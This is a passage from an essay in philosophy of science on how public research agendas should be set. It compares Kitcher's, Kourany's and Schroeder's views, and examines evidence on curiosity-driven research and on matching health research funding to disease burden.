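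This matters for public control because, if evidence could never settle which of two accounts to use, somebody's values would have to decide. The stone tools don't obviously meet Kitcher's challenge, since people may have used them for both purposes and further evidence could help to decide. But governments and doctors act on current theories while the evidence is still incomplete. So even if Longino loses the argument about what is ultimately true, she can still be right that the public has an interest in how scientists interpret their data. Kitcher moved partly towards her view in 2011, when he extended his ideal to the acceptance of results.

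### Kourany's substantive standard

Kourany's *Philosophy of Science after Feminism* (2010) opens, according to Forge's review of the same title, with statements from international bodies such as UNICEF about women's lower wages, the preference for sons in many countries, and violence against women. Kourany argues that psychology, biology, history, economics and medical research could help with these problems but often haven't.

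Kourany proposes an ideal of socially responsible science, in which sound social values guide research from the choice of questions to the communication of results. These values must be ones "that can be morally justified" (quoted in Lacey 2013, *Rehabilitating Neutrality*). She also requires research to meet the ordinary standards of evidence, however good its values, and holds that strong evidence does not excuse racist or sexist research.

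For Kitcher, an agenda is right because ideal deliberators would choose it. Kourany could call an agenda wrong because it keeps women unequal, without knowing what any deliberators would think of it. This gives her a more direct way to criticize existing priorities, but it also requires her to defend her account of equality, whereas Kitcher in 2001 hoped to leave such questions to the deliberators.

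In *A new program for philosophy of science?*, Giere responded to an earlier statement of Kourany's programme, objecting that its political part lies outside the professional work of philosophers of science. The objection may be fair as a description of philosophers' professional role, but it does not bear on whether research ought to meet Kourany's standard.

### Preferences adapted to injustice

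A standard that doesn't depend on preferences is attractive partly because people learn to want less. An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to what seems available. Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, as evidence that people can adjust even their view of their own health in this way. In Singur, near Calcutta, 48.5 percent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of widows, although widows were an especially deprived group.

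The argument against Kitcher is that his deliberators begin with people's existing wishes, and unjust treatment may already have led some people to wish for less. Endometriosis, for example, is a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, often causing severe pain. A woman who has heard since school that such pain is normal may not ask for research on it. Mutual engagement may not help, because the other deliberators may listen carefully and give full weight to a request that is far too small.

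Tutoring would help her more. Once she learned that her pain had a cause researchers could investigate, she might well ask for a treatment. Tutoring would do less for someone who knew this but had come to believe that her pain mattered less than other people's.

Kitcher has a further answer, since he distinguishes people's real needs from the wishes they feel. Eigi cites Kitcher's example of someone who wants to keep using natural resources as usual without realizing that this will harm her grandchildren, whose welfare she cares about more. The same distinction could apply to a woman who has learned to put up with pain. But if her stated wishes don't settle what she needs, someone else has to judge, and outsiders are often wrong. Kitcher himself describes scientists who offered to develop a vaccine for the children of an African tribe. The tribe's representatives asked for a goat vaccine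 instead, because the children would not survive without the herds.

Kitcher can take people's wishes as they are, and risk including wishes that come from resignation, or correct them using a view about what makes a life go well. If he corrects them, he relies on a substantive standard, much as Kourany does. She is more open about it, but she faces the same risk of mistaking an unfamiliar priority for a distorted one. It would be safer to ask people again after they have learned what is possible and talked to others in their situation, and to overrule them only with strong evidence that something is still distorting their judgement.

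### Mills on ideal theory

In *“Ideal Theory” as Ideology*, Charles Mills (2005) criticized political philosophers for reasoning about idealized people and institutions. He argued that this tends to leave out the oppression that shaped real ones, and that the omission serves those who benefit from that oppression. He was mainly criticizing theories of justice such as Rawls's, but the same criticism seems to apply to the ideal deliberators in well-ordered science, who understand and care about everyone.

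One defence is that a model of ideal people makes no claims about real people, so it can't misdescribe them. Kitcher also uses his model to find neglected groups, as in his example of the contraceptive pill. These replies answer the charge that his ideal must hide oppression. Mills's complaint is more serious when ideal deliberators must choose among options that an unjust history has produced.

Suppose deliberators give 50 points each to preventing heart disease in men and in women. After decades of trials on men, researchers have better methods for treating them, so experts put the next project's chance of success at 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women. Multiplied by these chances, the men's project scores 30 and the women's 15. If the budget covers only one, the men's project is funded, even though everyone values the two goals equally. Its success may then widen the gap between men's and women's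 treatment. Deliberators who looked further ahead might fund the groundwork that women's treatment lacks. Kourany's standard would give them a reason to do so even if the groundwork never became the better investment.

### Who decides which values are sound

Kourany's standard needs someone to say which values are morally justified. Brown (2012), in *The source and status of values for socially responsible science*, notes that she sometimes leaves this to society and sometimes writes as if philosophical argument could settle it. In response to disagreement about values, she points to large areas of agreement, citing statements by the United Nations and the World Health Organization. Brown asks whether philosophers should decide where reasonable people disagree, or scientists should follow their consciences, or the public should deliberate. He describes Kitcher's ideal deliberators as a compromise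 between a democratic impulse and a preference for philosophical procedures over participation.

As a practical measure, Kourany proposes that professional societies adopt detailed ethics codes, written with help from philosophers, scientists and the people their research affects. Brown doubts that such codes could settle particular cases. They seem especially unlikely to settle budget questions. If a code required medical research to promote women's equality, a funder would still have to decide for itself how to divide its money between research on menopause and research on ovarian cancer.

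Brown also worries about dogmatism. Kourany expects that if a sexist stereotype were true, research based on rejecting it would keep failing and scientists would eventually abandon that research. Brown replies, following Feyerabend, that there may never be a point at which persisting becomes irrational. He approves of her refusal to let evidence automatically override values, but wants researchers to be able to revise their values as well as their theories when an inquiry stops making progress. A funder could apply this by being willing to revise its idea of fairness in response to research findings.

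Andrew Schroeder's *Thinking about Values in Science* gives a reason to prefer democratic values even when other values are ethically better. It distinguishes ethical standards, which concern what is good or right, from political standards, which concern who may decide for people who disagree. An official may have good ethical reasons to promote one religion over another and still not be entitled to do so in office. Kourany's demand for morally justified values looks mainly ethical on this distinction, while Schroeder classes Kitcher's 2011 book as political. An NIH director could therefore be right about what equality requires and still lack the authority to impose her view.

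Schroeder's main example in *Democratic Values* shows how much such a view can matter. In 1996 the Global Burden of Disease Study reported that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5 percent of the world's disease burden. Schroeder traces much of this to two value judgements. The researchers gave more weight to health losses in the near future than to later ones, and more weight to losses in the middle years of life than to losses in infancy or old age. Without these weights, the share fell to 5.6 percent. The researchers had defensible reasons for both weights, which they later dropped, but anyone who used the 1996 figure to set research priorities was also relying on their value judgements.

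Schroeder doesn't think disclosure would solve this problem. He counted more than ten value choices that affected the study's results, and a layperson couldn't work out how they interacted. He also doesn't want people to rely on scientists who share their values, because that would be impractical and politicize science. He proposes that scientists who have to appeal to values should use those of the public or its representatives. He is mainly explaining when people should trust scientific results, but his argument applies at least as well to setting priorities for publicly funded research, where the disagreement is more openly about values.

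The obvious difficulty is that the public's values may be sexist. Schroeder argues in *The Limits of Democratizing Science* that, in a limited set of cases, a scientist may set aside public values she finds morally unacceptable. The restriction is sensible, but it reintroduces part of Kourany's problem, because someone has to judge which cases qualify. Representatives may also represent some people badly. At the start of 1977, women held 18 of the 535 seats in Congress.

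### Women's health research

In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised companies to exclude women who could become pregnant from the early stages of most drug trials. The agency had a serious reason for caution, because the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects. But the advice covered even women who used contraception or did not intend to become pregnant, and it left doctors with less information about how drugs affected women.

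Some large prevention trials also left women out. The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin on 22,071 male doctors and reported in 1989 that it cut the risk of a first heart attack by 44 percent. The Women's Health Study later tested a lower dose on nearly 40,000 women, and in 2005 its researchers reported fewer strokes but no significant reduction in heart attacks. The difference in dose makes the trials hard to compare directly, but the results show why doctors couldn't assume that the finding for men applied to women.

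In 1986, the NIH adopted a policy of encouraging researchers to include women in their studies. Women in Congress and their allies pressed for an audit, which found in 1990 that the agency had done little to carry out the policy. Congress then passed the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, which required researchers to include women and members of minority groups in NIH-funded clinical research. The act also required them to design large trials that could detect whether a treatment affected these groups differently, and it did not allow cost as a reason for excluding them.

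Kitcher's deliberators would probably have rejected the blanket exclusion of women from clinical trials. Half of the deliberators would represent women, tutors would explain how the missing data affected women's treatment, and pregnancy tests could remove much of the danger to a fetus. Kourany's standard leads to the same conclusion more quickly, because the exclusion made medical knowledge worse for women than for men.

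The aspirin trial is harder for Kitcher's account to handle, at least in its 2001 version. Preventing heart attacks was a good goal, and deliberators could have put it on the agenda without discussing whom to recruit, which is a question of method. To get an answer that covered women, they would have had to ask for one specifically. Longino's objection to the boundary around methods is strong here, and Congress did regulate methods by law in 1993. But the law is also evidence for Schroeder's view, since elected representatives imposed an egalitarian requirement that the NIH had failed to enforce on its own.

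Including women in clinical trials left open how much to spend on research into their health. In *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2024), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, estimated that women's health research received 8.8 percent of NIH research spending from 2013 to 2023, with the share falling from 9.7 to 7.9 percent. They recommended a new NIH institute and about $15.7 billion in additional funding over five years.

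Much NIH research concerns basic biology or diseases that affect both sexes, so the 8.8 percent figure doesn't mean that men's health received the rest, and equality doesn't require a share of 50 percent. A 2021 study by Arthur Mirin in the Journal of Women's Health is more informative because it compared the NIH funding for diseases that mainly affect one sex with the burden they cause. In nearly three-quarters of cases the funding favoured men, either because a disease that mainly affects women received too little for its burden or because one that mainly affects men received too much.

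Kitcher's informed deliberators and Kourany would both have good reason to want more research on women's health, but neither approach determines how much to spend on it. Kourany would have to say whether equality means equal spending, spending in proportion to disease burden, or extra spending to make up for past neglect, and Kitcher's deliberators would have to choose among the same options. Women's health is also a fairly easy case for Kitcher's procedure, because women are about half the population and so are harder to outvote than people with a rare illness.

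The two approaches would clearly differ if women knew about the past neglect, had not become resigned to it, and still preferred to spend the extra $3 billion a year on childhood cancer. Kitcher would have to accept their choice. Kourany could object that it left women unequal, but she would then be overruling well-informed women for the sake of women's equality. Schroeder's argument seems stronger here for a public funder such as the NIH, but it has less force against a private foundation such as the Gates Foundation, which didn't need the public's agreement to fund research on women's health.

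## Unforeseeable payoffs of curiosity-driven research

Longino and Kourany wanted public values to reach further into research. An older objection to public influence is that if citizens steer science towards needs they can already name, they may lose discoveries that nobody knew to ask for. Deliberators in 1890 who wanted better surgery would hardly have funded experiments on electrical discharges in glass tubes, yet Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays during such experiments in 1895.

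### Bush and Polanyi

Bush (1945) gave the American version of this argument in *Science The Endless Frontier*, a report on postwar science that President Roosevelt had requested. He wrote that progress comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". Discoveries that matter to medicine often come from distant fields, so he thought better treatments for heart disease or cancer would probably come from work on something else. Nobody could accurately predict what any one investigation would yield, but he thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would prove highly useful.

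In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) tried to explain why letting scientists choose their own problems should also be efficient. He imagined several people trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces in any share will fit together. Giving everyone a complete set helps only a little, because the team will hardly beat its best member. They do much better working on one puzzle in sight of each other, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others see what can be done next, and whoever is best placed does it. If a supervisor directed every move, the team could go no faster than the supervisor could think. Polanyi held that scientists coordinate as people sharing one puzzle do, by reading one another's results.

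This is a good argument against an authority that tells each scientist what to do next. It is less helpful for setting an agenda, because the helpers have only one puzzle and all want it finished. Suppose there are five puzzles and too few people to finish them all. The helpers can't learn from watching one another's moves which picture is most worth having, and many may crowd around the puzzle that is coming together fastest. A society could decide how many people work on each puzzle and still let them choose their own moves.

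Polanyi thought scientists could also decide how to divide money among fields. He argued that each scientist can judge the fields next to her own, and that these overlapping judgements connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Funders should therefore move money towards whichever fields promise the most scientific merit. He assessed merit by a contribution's plausibility, accuracy, theoretical importance, intrinsic interest and originality, but not by how much anyone needs the result.

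Polanyi's evidence that planning fails is thin. In 1945 a British government committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it "vague and trivial". The society eventually singled out seven proposals for new schools of research, but the universities largely ignored them. Polanyi concluded that no central authority could improve on the spontaneous growth of science. But the society was only giving advice, so the episode is weak evidence of what a funder with a budget could do. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science seriously but thinks his main conclusions need to be more moderate.

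### Three claims that need separate evidence

The objection combines three claims: nobody can predict which research will pay off, scientists can predict it better than other people, and research pays off more often when scientists choose freely. People often fail to distinguish these claims, although the first two conflict. If nobody can predict payoffs, the reason for letting scientists choose can't be that they predict better.

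Polanyi's best-known example of this unpredictability comes from January 1945, when he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme and someone asked them about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any. Within months the atomic bomb had exploded, and Polanyi took it as an application of Einstein's equation relating mass and energy. The example is imperfect, since thousands of people were already building the bomb in secret and some of them could have answered the question. But Einstein could not have had the bomb in mind when he started work on relativity because, as Polanyi notes, a dozen or more major discoveries still had to come first.

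Unpredictability alone slightly favours targeted research over free choice. Suppose there are 1,000 possible projects, each with a 2 percent chance of an important use that nobody can foresee, and a society can fund 100 of them. Scientists who pick the 100 they find most interesting will get two such uses on average. A parliament that picks 100 for their bearing on public health will also average two, as will someone who picks at random. But the parliament's projects may also improve public health as intended. Bush and Polanyi's conclusion that free choice produces more payoffs therefore requires curiosity-driven projects to have a higher rate of unforeseen payoffs than targeted ones.

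Scientists' foresight might raise the rate, but it seems limited. In the jigsaw, an experienced helper sees the next move sooner than a newcomer, but neither can see the finished picture. Similarly, scientists can often tell which experiment to do next, but recognizing that an experiment will matter to farmers in thirty years is a different skill. Polanyi himself called practical benefits "doubly unpredictable".

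### Where surprises come from

The philosophers Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy question whether curiosity-driven research is the best source of unexpected results. In *Serendipity* (2016), they argue that research inspired by a practical use is a better source. In *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), they propose three conditions that make surprises more likely, and urge people who debate science policy to pay less attention to scientists' freedom to set the agenda and more to whether research is organized flexibly.

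Practical research can produce surprises because it applies theories in untidy conditions, where expectations often fail. Around 1990, researchers at an American plant biotechnology company gave petunias an extra copy of a pigment gene, hoping for deeper purple flowers. Many of the flowers came out white because the added gene had somehow silenced both itself and the plant's own copy. In 1998, biologists studying worms explained how double-stranded RNA can silence a gene, and drug companies have since used the mechanism to make medicines.

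One case can't settle which kind of research produces more surprises, and this one needed both kinds. But it shows that research with a commercial aim can produce a surprise. It also supports the emphasis on flexibility, since a researcher who gets white petunias instead of purple ones needs time and money to find out why. A funder that chose the problem could keep much of what Bush valued, but only if it let researchers follow up odd results.

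### Tracing successes backwards

In the 1960s two American agencies sponsored historical studies of how useful technologies had come about, and the studies reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. Teams compared each one with its predecessor and traced the new ideas that had improved it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) lists 710 "events", each a novel idea and the work that tested it. In 61 percent of them, the researchers were trying to meet the requirements of a specific system. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, had reported in *Science* in 1967 that only 0.3 percent of the events came from undirected science.

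The NSF, which mainly funds basic research, sponsored a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a technique for studying unstable chemicals). The investigators traced the events that led to these innovations as far back as the 1850s. They classified about 70 percent of the events as "nonmission" research, done to understand something without special regard for its use.

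Each study's findings supported its sponsor's budget. Critics of Project Hindsight blamed its result on its short time frame, because it counted only work done after 1945, and most nonmission research in TRACES came 20 years or more before the innovation. The time frame explains only part of the difference. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission, and about 49 of those happened more than 20 years before the innovation. Removing those 49 would leave 21 nonmission events. Even if all 30 other events were recent enough to keep, nonmission research would still make up 21 of the remaining 51, or 41 percent, compared with 0.3 percent in Project Hindsight.

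The rest of the gap must come from what the investigators chose to study and how they classified it. Project Hindsight counted only knowledge that a new weapon used and its predecessor didn't, which excluded Newton's laws because both weapons relied on them. TRACES looked at new kinds of invention and gave its investigators wide discretion over what counted as nonmission research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering acknowledged that Project Hindsight had not examined the role of basic science, and doubted that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

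Project Hindsight found that several important scientific contributions came from outside the circle of recognized experts. In the cases the investigators sampled, the researchers' peers had known about the work and disagreed sharply about its merit. Each successful researcher had then left the group and found new funding. The investigators concluded that every field needs more than one funder. This conclusion challenges Polanyi's view that grants should follow the prevailing opinion of scientists, though he admitted that this opinion could suppress original work for a time.

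Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps feared that politicians would apply the lesson of Project Hindsight to medical research, and in 1976 they published a study of the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. According to *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), a post by Speaking of Research, a group that advocates for animal research, they and their consultants examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 essential to those advances. They then selected the key articles and classified 62 percent of them as basic research.

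Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They concluded that the method, as published, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then used publication databases to trace the research behind five advances, and found that between 2 and 21 percent of it was basic. They warn against reading too much into these figures because this method had serious limitations. The two studies also covered different areas of medicine. But if the share of basic research can fall from 62 percent to 2 percent when the field and method change, it is a poor basis for setting a research budget.

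All these studies start from successes. This is their main problem, and better methods wouldn't fix it. Suppose historians trace ten great advances and find that six began in basic research and four in targeted research. If society funded 6,000 basic projects and 1,000 targeted ones, then one basic project in 1,000 led to a great advance, compared with one targeted project in 250. The historians would credit basic research with most of the advances, even though a targeted project was four times as likely to produce one. Lists of odd-sounding studies that turned out to be useful, such as the winners of the Golden Goose Award, also leave out the projects that led to nothing useful.

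Success stories also leave out what would have happened otherwise. If Röntgen had never studied discharge tubes, another physicist would probably have found X-rays within a few years, since many laboratories had the equipment. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it, so historians may see a clear path from a discovery to its use that nobody could have seen at the time. This makes planning look easier than it was.

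### Following grants forwards

A fairer comparison starts with the grants, including those that led to no application. *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) examined 365,380 grants, almost all those that the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2007. About 8 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, while 31 percent produced articles that a private company's patent later cited. For patents on marketed drugs, the figures were under 1 percent for direct links and 5 percent for citations. Most of the effect was therefore indirect, as Bush would have expected.

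Basic research did about as well as applied research. Company patents cited work from 35 percent of the grants that concerned a disease and 30 percent of those that didn't. Research on patients and other research had almost identical rates, and even work on simple organisms came close to work on more complex animals. Li and colleagues also compared projects that scientists had proposed themselves with projects submitted after the NIH asked for work on a stated problem, which is the closest their data come to a test of free choice. The two groups led to similar numbers of patents, but the work that the NIH had requested had slightly more links to approved drugs. Research that didn't concern a disease took longer to contribute to drugs but kept contributing for longer.

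These results count equally against cutting basic research as useless and against the claim that letting scientists choose their projects yields far more. But they don't show how often payoffs are unexpected, because the data don't distinguish a cancer grant that leads to a cancer drug from one that leads to an AIDS drug. Patent data also leave out unpatented benefits, such as the discovery that a common treatment does harm, and companies sometimes cite articles for legal reasons. The scientists who proposed their own projects weren't following curiosity alone, since they knew they were applying to a medical funder.

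### How large a reserve the ideal could justify

Kitcher has a good reply in Bush's remark that research results are unpredictable individually but certain in aggregate. An insurer can't predict which customers will die this year but can still work out how much money to set aside. Kitcher's deliberators could likewise learn how often open-ended research has produced useful results and reserve part of the budget for it. Citizens would decide the size of the reserve, and scientists would be free to choose the projects.

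Bush's plan was close to this. Universities would control the method and scope of their research, but the agency that funded them would answer to the president and, through him, to Congress. Polanyi expected voters to support knowledge for its own sake, and urged universities to ask for money "on their own genuine grounds". A reserve would let them do so, because applicants could then study something interesting without promising a cure.

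In principle, deliberators should enlarge the reserve for open-ended research until an extra dollar there would do as much good, by their own weights, as an extra dollar of targeted research. Suppose that both kinds of research have diminishing returns, with four times the money yielding twice the benefit. Let *r* be the benefit of open-ended research divided by that of targeted research when each receives the same amount. The best share for the reserve is then *r*² / (1 + *r*²).

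| Benefit of open-ended research relative to targeted research (*r*) | Best share for the reserve |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |

The share depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. If the patent rates of 30 and 35 percent measured benefit, *r* would be about 0.86 and the reserve would be about 42 percent. But the benefits may also arrive at different times. In Project Hindsight, basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. If deliberators discounted later benefits by 3 percent a year, that difference would cut the reserve to about 28 percent. Kitcher's 2011 deliberators include representatives of people not yet born, who would object to discounting a benefit just because it came later.

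Fairness is a reason for a smaller reserve, because nobody can direct an unforeseen benefit to the people who need it most. Companies will usually decide which discoveries to turn into products, so the benefits are likely to go first to people who can pay. A country that relied on open-ended research to help people with neglected diseases might wait a long time. On the other hand, deliberators may want some knowledge for its own sake, though if Magnus is right about curiosity, there is no exact amount they would want to spend on it.

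A reserve of anywhere from a tenth to a half of public research money therefore seems defensible. A reserve close to zero is hard to defend when basic grants contribute to patents almost as often as applied ones. Giving scientists the whole budget is just as hard to defend, and Bush's own example of penicillin counts against it. He reported that government coordination took the drug from the laboratory to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed.

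Planners may also find it hard to leave a reserve alone. The philosopher Peter Vickers points out that the US National Academies' 2018 strategy for studying planets around other stars gave "Expect the unexpected" as a general principle of the field, but for the next 150 pages its recommendations relied on what astronomers expected to find. He considers adopting the investor's balanced portfolio, with a mix of low-, medium- and high-risk projects. He thinks this would suit much of science, but that the comparison with investing only partly holds for exploratory research.

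### Drawing lots

Someone still has to choose the projects within the reserve, and reviewers can't tell in advance which ones will have unforeseeable payoffs. Shaw's lottery among acceptable proposals therefore suits this kind of research better than research with a clear goal. A lottery would also reduce the influence of fashion, since a proposal that most of the field found dull would have the same chance as a popular one.

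A lottery wastes whatever foresight reviewers have. A funder could limit the waste by paying for the few proposals that every reviewer considers outstanding and drawing lots among the others. The case for a lottery would also weaken if forecasts improved, for instance through AI systems that predict discoveries.

New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to award small grants for unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants that Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63 percent accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40 percent accepted one for other kinds of grants. This distinction seems sensible, though people who apply to a lottery may favor lotteries more than most scientists do.

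A funder could also use random assignment to create the control group that David Goodstein said the history of science lacks. It could give half of a group of scientists, chosen at random, money to study whatever they liked, and give the other half money to work on a stated problem. Evaluators could later count the unforeseen uses of each half's research. The experiment would have to be very large. If 2 percent of the projects in one half and 3 percent in the other led to an important unforeseen use, the funder would need nearly 4,000 projects in each half to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It might also have to wait more than 20 years for the answer.

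## Disease burden and health research spending as a test

Research aimed at a known need is easier to judge than research with unforeseeable uses, at least in medicine, where people can compare the harm a disease does with the money funders spend on it. Kitcher relies on this comparison to show that his ideal has content. In 2011 he admitted that it is often "hard to predict" what ideal deliberators would decide, but he was confident about health research, where he thought they would reject the present division of money and adopt the fair-share principle. Under this principle, comparably tractable diseases receive money in proportion to the suffering they cause. In Reiss and Kitcher's example, a respiratory infection that causes twice the burden of a certain cancer should get about twice the money if the approaches to both look equally promising.

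The complaint behind the principle predates well-ordered science. Millum, Sandman and Pinxten (2024), in *Ethics and health research priority setting*, trace it to a 1990 report by the Commission on Health Research for Development, which found that most illness was in poor countries, while most health research concerned the problems of rich ones. People came to call this the 10/90 gap, after the claim that less than 10 percent of the world's health research money went to the conditions that caused 90 percent of the disease burden.

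### Calculating a fair share

The usual measure of burden is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Epidemiologists count the years people lose by dying earlier than a reference life expectancy. They then add the years people live with a condition, multiplied by a weight for how disabling it is. If the reference life expectancy is 85 and a condition has a weight of 0.1, a child who dies of it at 5 adds 80 DALYs, and an adult who lives with it for 20 years adds 2.

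James Flory and Kitcher first applied the fair-share principle to malaria and tuberculosis in 2004, using both deaths and DALYs. The two measures gave similar results. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, explains that this is unsurprising, because both diseases kill many young people. As a formula, the principle is:

*fair share = (DALYs from the disease ÷ DALYs from all diseases) × research budget*

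Reiss and Kitcher give figures for 2001, when the world lost 1,470 million DALYs and spent $105.9 billion on health research. Malaria caused 46.49 million of those DALYs, or about 3.2 percent. Its fair share of the research spending was therefore about $3.3 billion, but funders spent $288 million on it.

| Condition | DALYs (millions) | Share of burden | Fair share | Actual spending | Actual as a percentage of fair share |
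|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46.49 | 3.2% | $3.3 billion | $288 million | 9% |
| Tuberculosis | 34.74 | 2.4% | $2.5 billion | $378 million | 15% |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148.19 | 10.1% | $10.7 billion | $9.4 billion | 88% |
| Diabetes | 16.19 | 1.1% | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion | 142% |

These are large shortfalls for malaria and tuberculosis, but Kitcher has sometimes described the problem as even worse. In 2011 he wrote that many diseases of the poor receive about "one-hundredth of their fair share", whereas malaria received about a twelfth. Reiss and Kitcher also cite an estimate that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis together received only 0.31 percent of health research money, but their own 2001 figures give 0.63 percent for malaria and tuberculosis alone. The two estimates come from different editions of the same organization's report, and they can't both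 be right unless they measure different things. The 10/90 slogan is also imprecise, since cardiovascular disease alone received almost 9 percent of the money.

### Research and burden since 1999

In a more recent comparison, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public*, Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) counted publications instead of dollars. They took 8.6 million articles on particular diseases, published from 1999 to 2021, that librarians had already tagged with subject headings. A large language model helped match those headings to 16 groups of diseases, and physicians checked a sample of the matches. The team then compared each group's share of the articles with its share of the world's DALYs.

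Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had more research than their burden would justify. Cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections, and conditions of mothers and newborns had less. Diabetes and kidney disease had roughly the amount their burden would justify. In general, the diseases that mainly affect research-intensive regions received the most research relative to their burden. Article counts are a rough measure, because a trial with 20,000 patients and a report on a single patient each count once.

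The mismatch fell by about half between 1999 and 2019 because infectious diseases had become less of a burden, while research priorities had hardly changed. Schmallenbach and colleagues found this by recalculating the trend twice. They got almost the same decline when they kept each disease's share of research at its 1999 level and let the burden change, but no decline when they kept the burden at its 1999 level and let research change. They also checked whether research followed burden after a delay of up to ten years, and found no sign that it did.

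A steady share of research can be reasonable even when a disease's burden falls. If earlier research helped to control an infection, cutting the research straight away could let the infection return. But this doesn't explain why research on cardiovascular disease didn't grow as its burden rose in much of Asia.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed that researchers can change direction quickly. In 2019, respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8 percent of the world's DALYs and were the subject of 3 percent of the articles. By 2021 their share of the burden had doubled to 16 percent, and their share of articles had at least quadrupled.

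If past trends continue, the team expects the mismatch to grow by about 50 percent between 2021 and 2050. It would grow sooner if the United States stopped paying for research led from other countries. The team simulated this by removing every article that acknowledged American public money and had a first author outside the United States. Withdrawing the money over five years made the mismatch 25 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Sub-Saharan Africa would lose the most, because American money supported 41 percent of its articles on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. The simulation probably overstates the loss, since some of these articles had other funders and other countries might replace part of the money.

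Poverty doesn't explain every gap. *Shifting patterns and competing explanations for infectious disease priority in global health* (Smith, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) compared the priority given to eight infectious diseases in aid, research, industry trials and the news. The order of priority didn't consistently follow the number of deaths in any of the four. Diarrhoeal diseases killed 2.4 times as many people as malaria between 2000 and 2019, yet the health aid database used in the study tracked malaria separately and had no category for diarrhoea.

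### The NIH's spending

The NIH is easier to check than most funders because it publishes its spending by disease. Its budget for fiscal 2025 was $47.035 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In June 2026 it released its fiscal 2025 spending figures for 332 categories, up from 215 categories in 2008. One project can count towards several categories, so the amounts don't add up to the budget. NIH (2026) also warns that some apparent decreases in 2025 come from a change in how it counts.

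The National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025) describes the NIH as using these categories to take disease burden into account when setting priorities. But according to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026), the agency "does not expressly budget by category". The amount for each disease mostly results from thousands of separate project decisions.

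In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) compared NIH funding for 26 diseases with five measures of their burden in the United States. In 2019, none of the measures explained much more than 5 percent of the variation in funding. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) explained the most over the whole period from 1994 to 2019, but never more than 23 percent. These figures exclude HIV/AIDS, which received so much money relative to its burden in the United States that including it would have weakened the relationship further.

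Older studies found a closer match. DALYs explained 39 percent of the variation in a 1999 study and 33 percent in a study of 2006 funding, according to *Comparing Pediatric Dermatology Research Funded by the US National Institutes of Health*. Carter and Gevorkian reused data from both studies and got much lower results, so the estimates evidently depend heavily on the choice of diseases and statistical method. Even in the highest estimate, DALYs don't explain most of the variation.

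Dementia is one of the diseases that weaken the relationship between burden and spending. In 2016 the government began a large increase in funding for Alzheimer's research, equal to about 5 percent of the NIH's budget. Carter and Gevorkian doubt that the disease's burden justifies the increase, and note that some researchers added mentions of Alzheimer's to barely related proposals. Millum (2022) provides a defence in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, arguing that research takes years to reach patients, so funders should consider the burden at that later time. Dementia caused 3.5 percent of the world's deaths in 2016, and the World Health Organization expects it to cause 7.1 percent in 2060. Spending that looks excessive for today's burden could be about right for the burden when the research reaches patients.

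The result also depends on which population's burden is counted. Tuberculosis causes 0.08 percent of DALYs in high-income countries and nearly 2 percent worldwide. If the NIH divided its whole 2025 budget in proportion to burden, tuberculosis would get about $38 million using the first figure and about $900 million using the second. Reiss and Kitcher state the principle for global resources, so a comparison with the American burden alone doesn't test it.

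A comparison that covers only one funder can also mislead. Millum notes that British government funders spent 13.2 percent of their disease-specific money on cancer in 2018, although cancer caused 19.7 percent of the country's disease burden. Including charities raises cancer's share of funding to about 26 percent, above its share of the burden. The NIH could likewise have good reason to spend less on a disease if others already fund research on it.

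### Severity, tractability and cost

Adding up DALYs counts many small losses the same as a few large ones. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37 percent of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8 percent. Under the fair-share principle, the two pairs would get almost the same research money if they were equally tractable. Many people would object, since a person with malaria usually has far more to lose than a person with a sore back.

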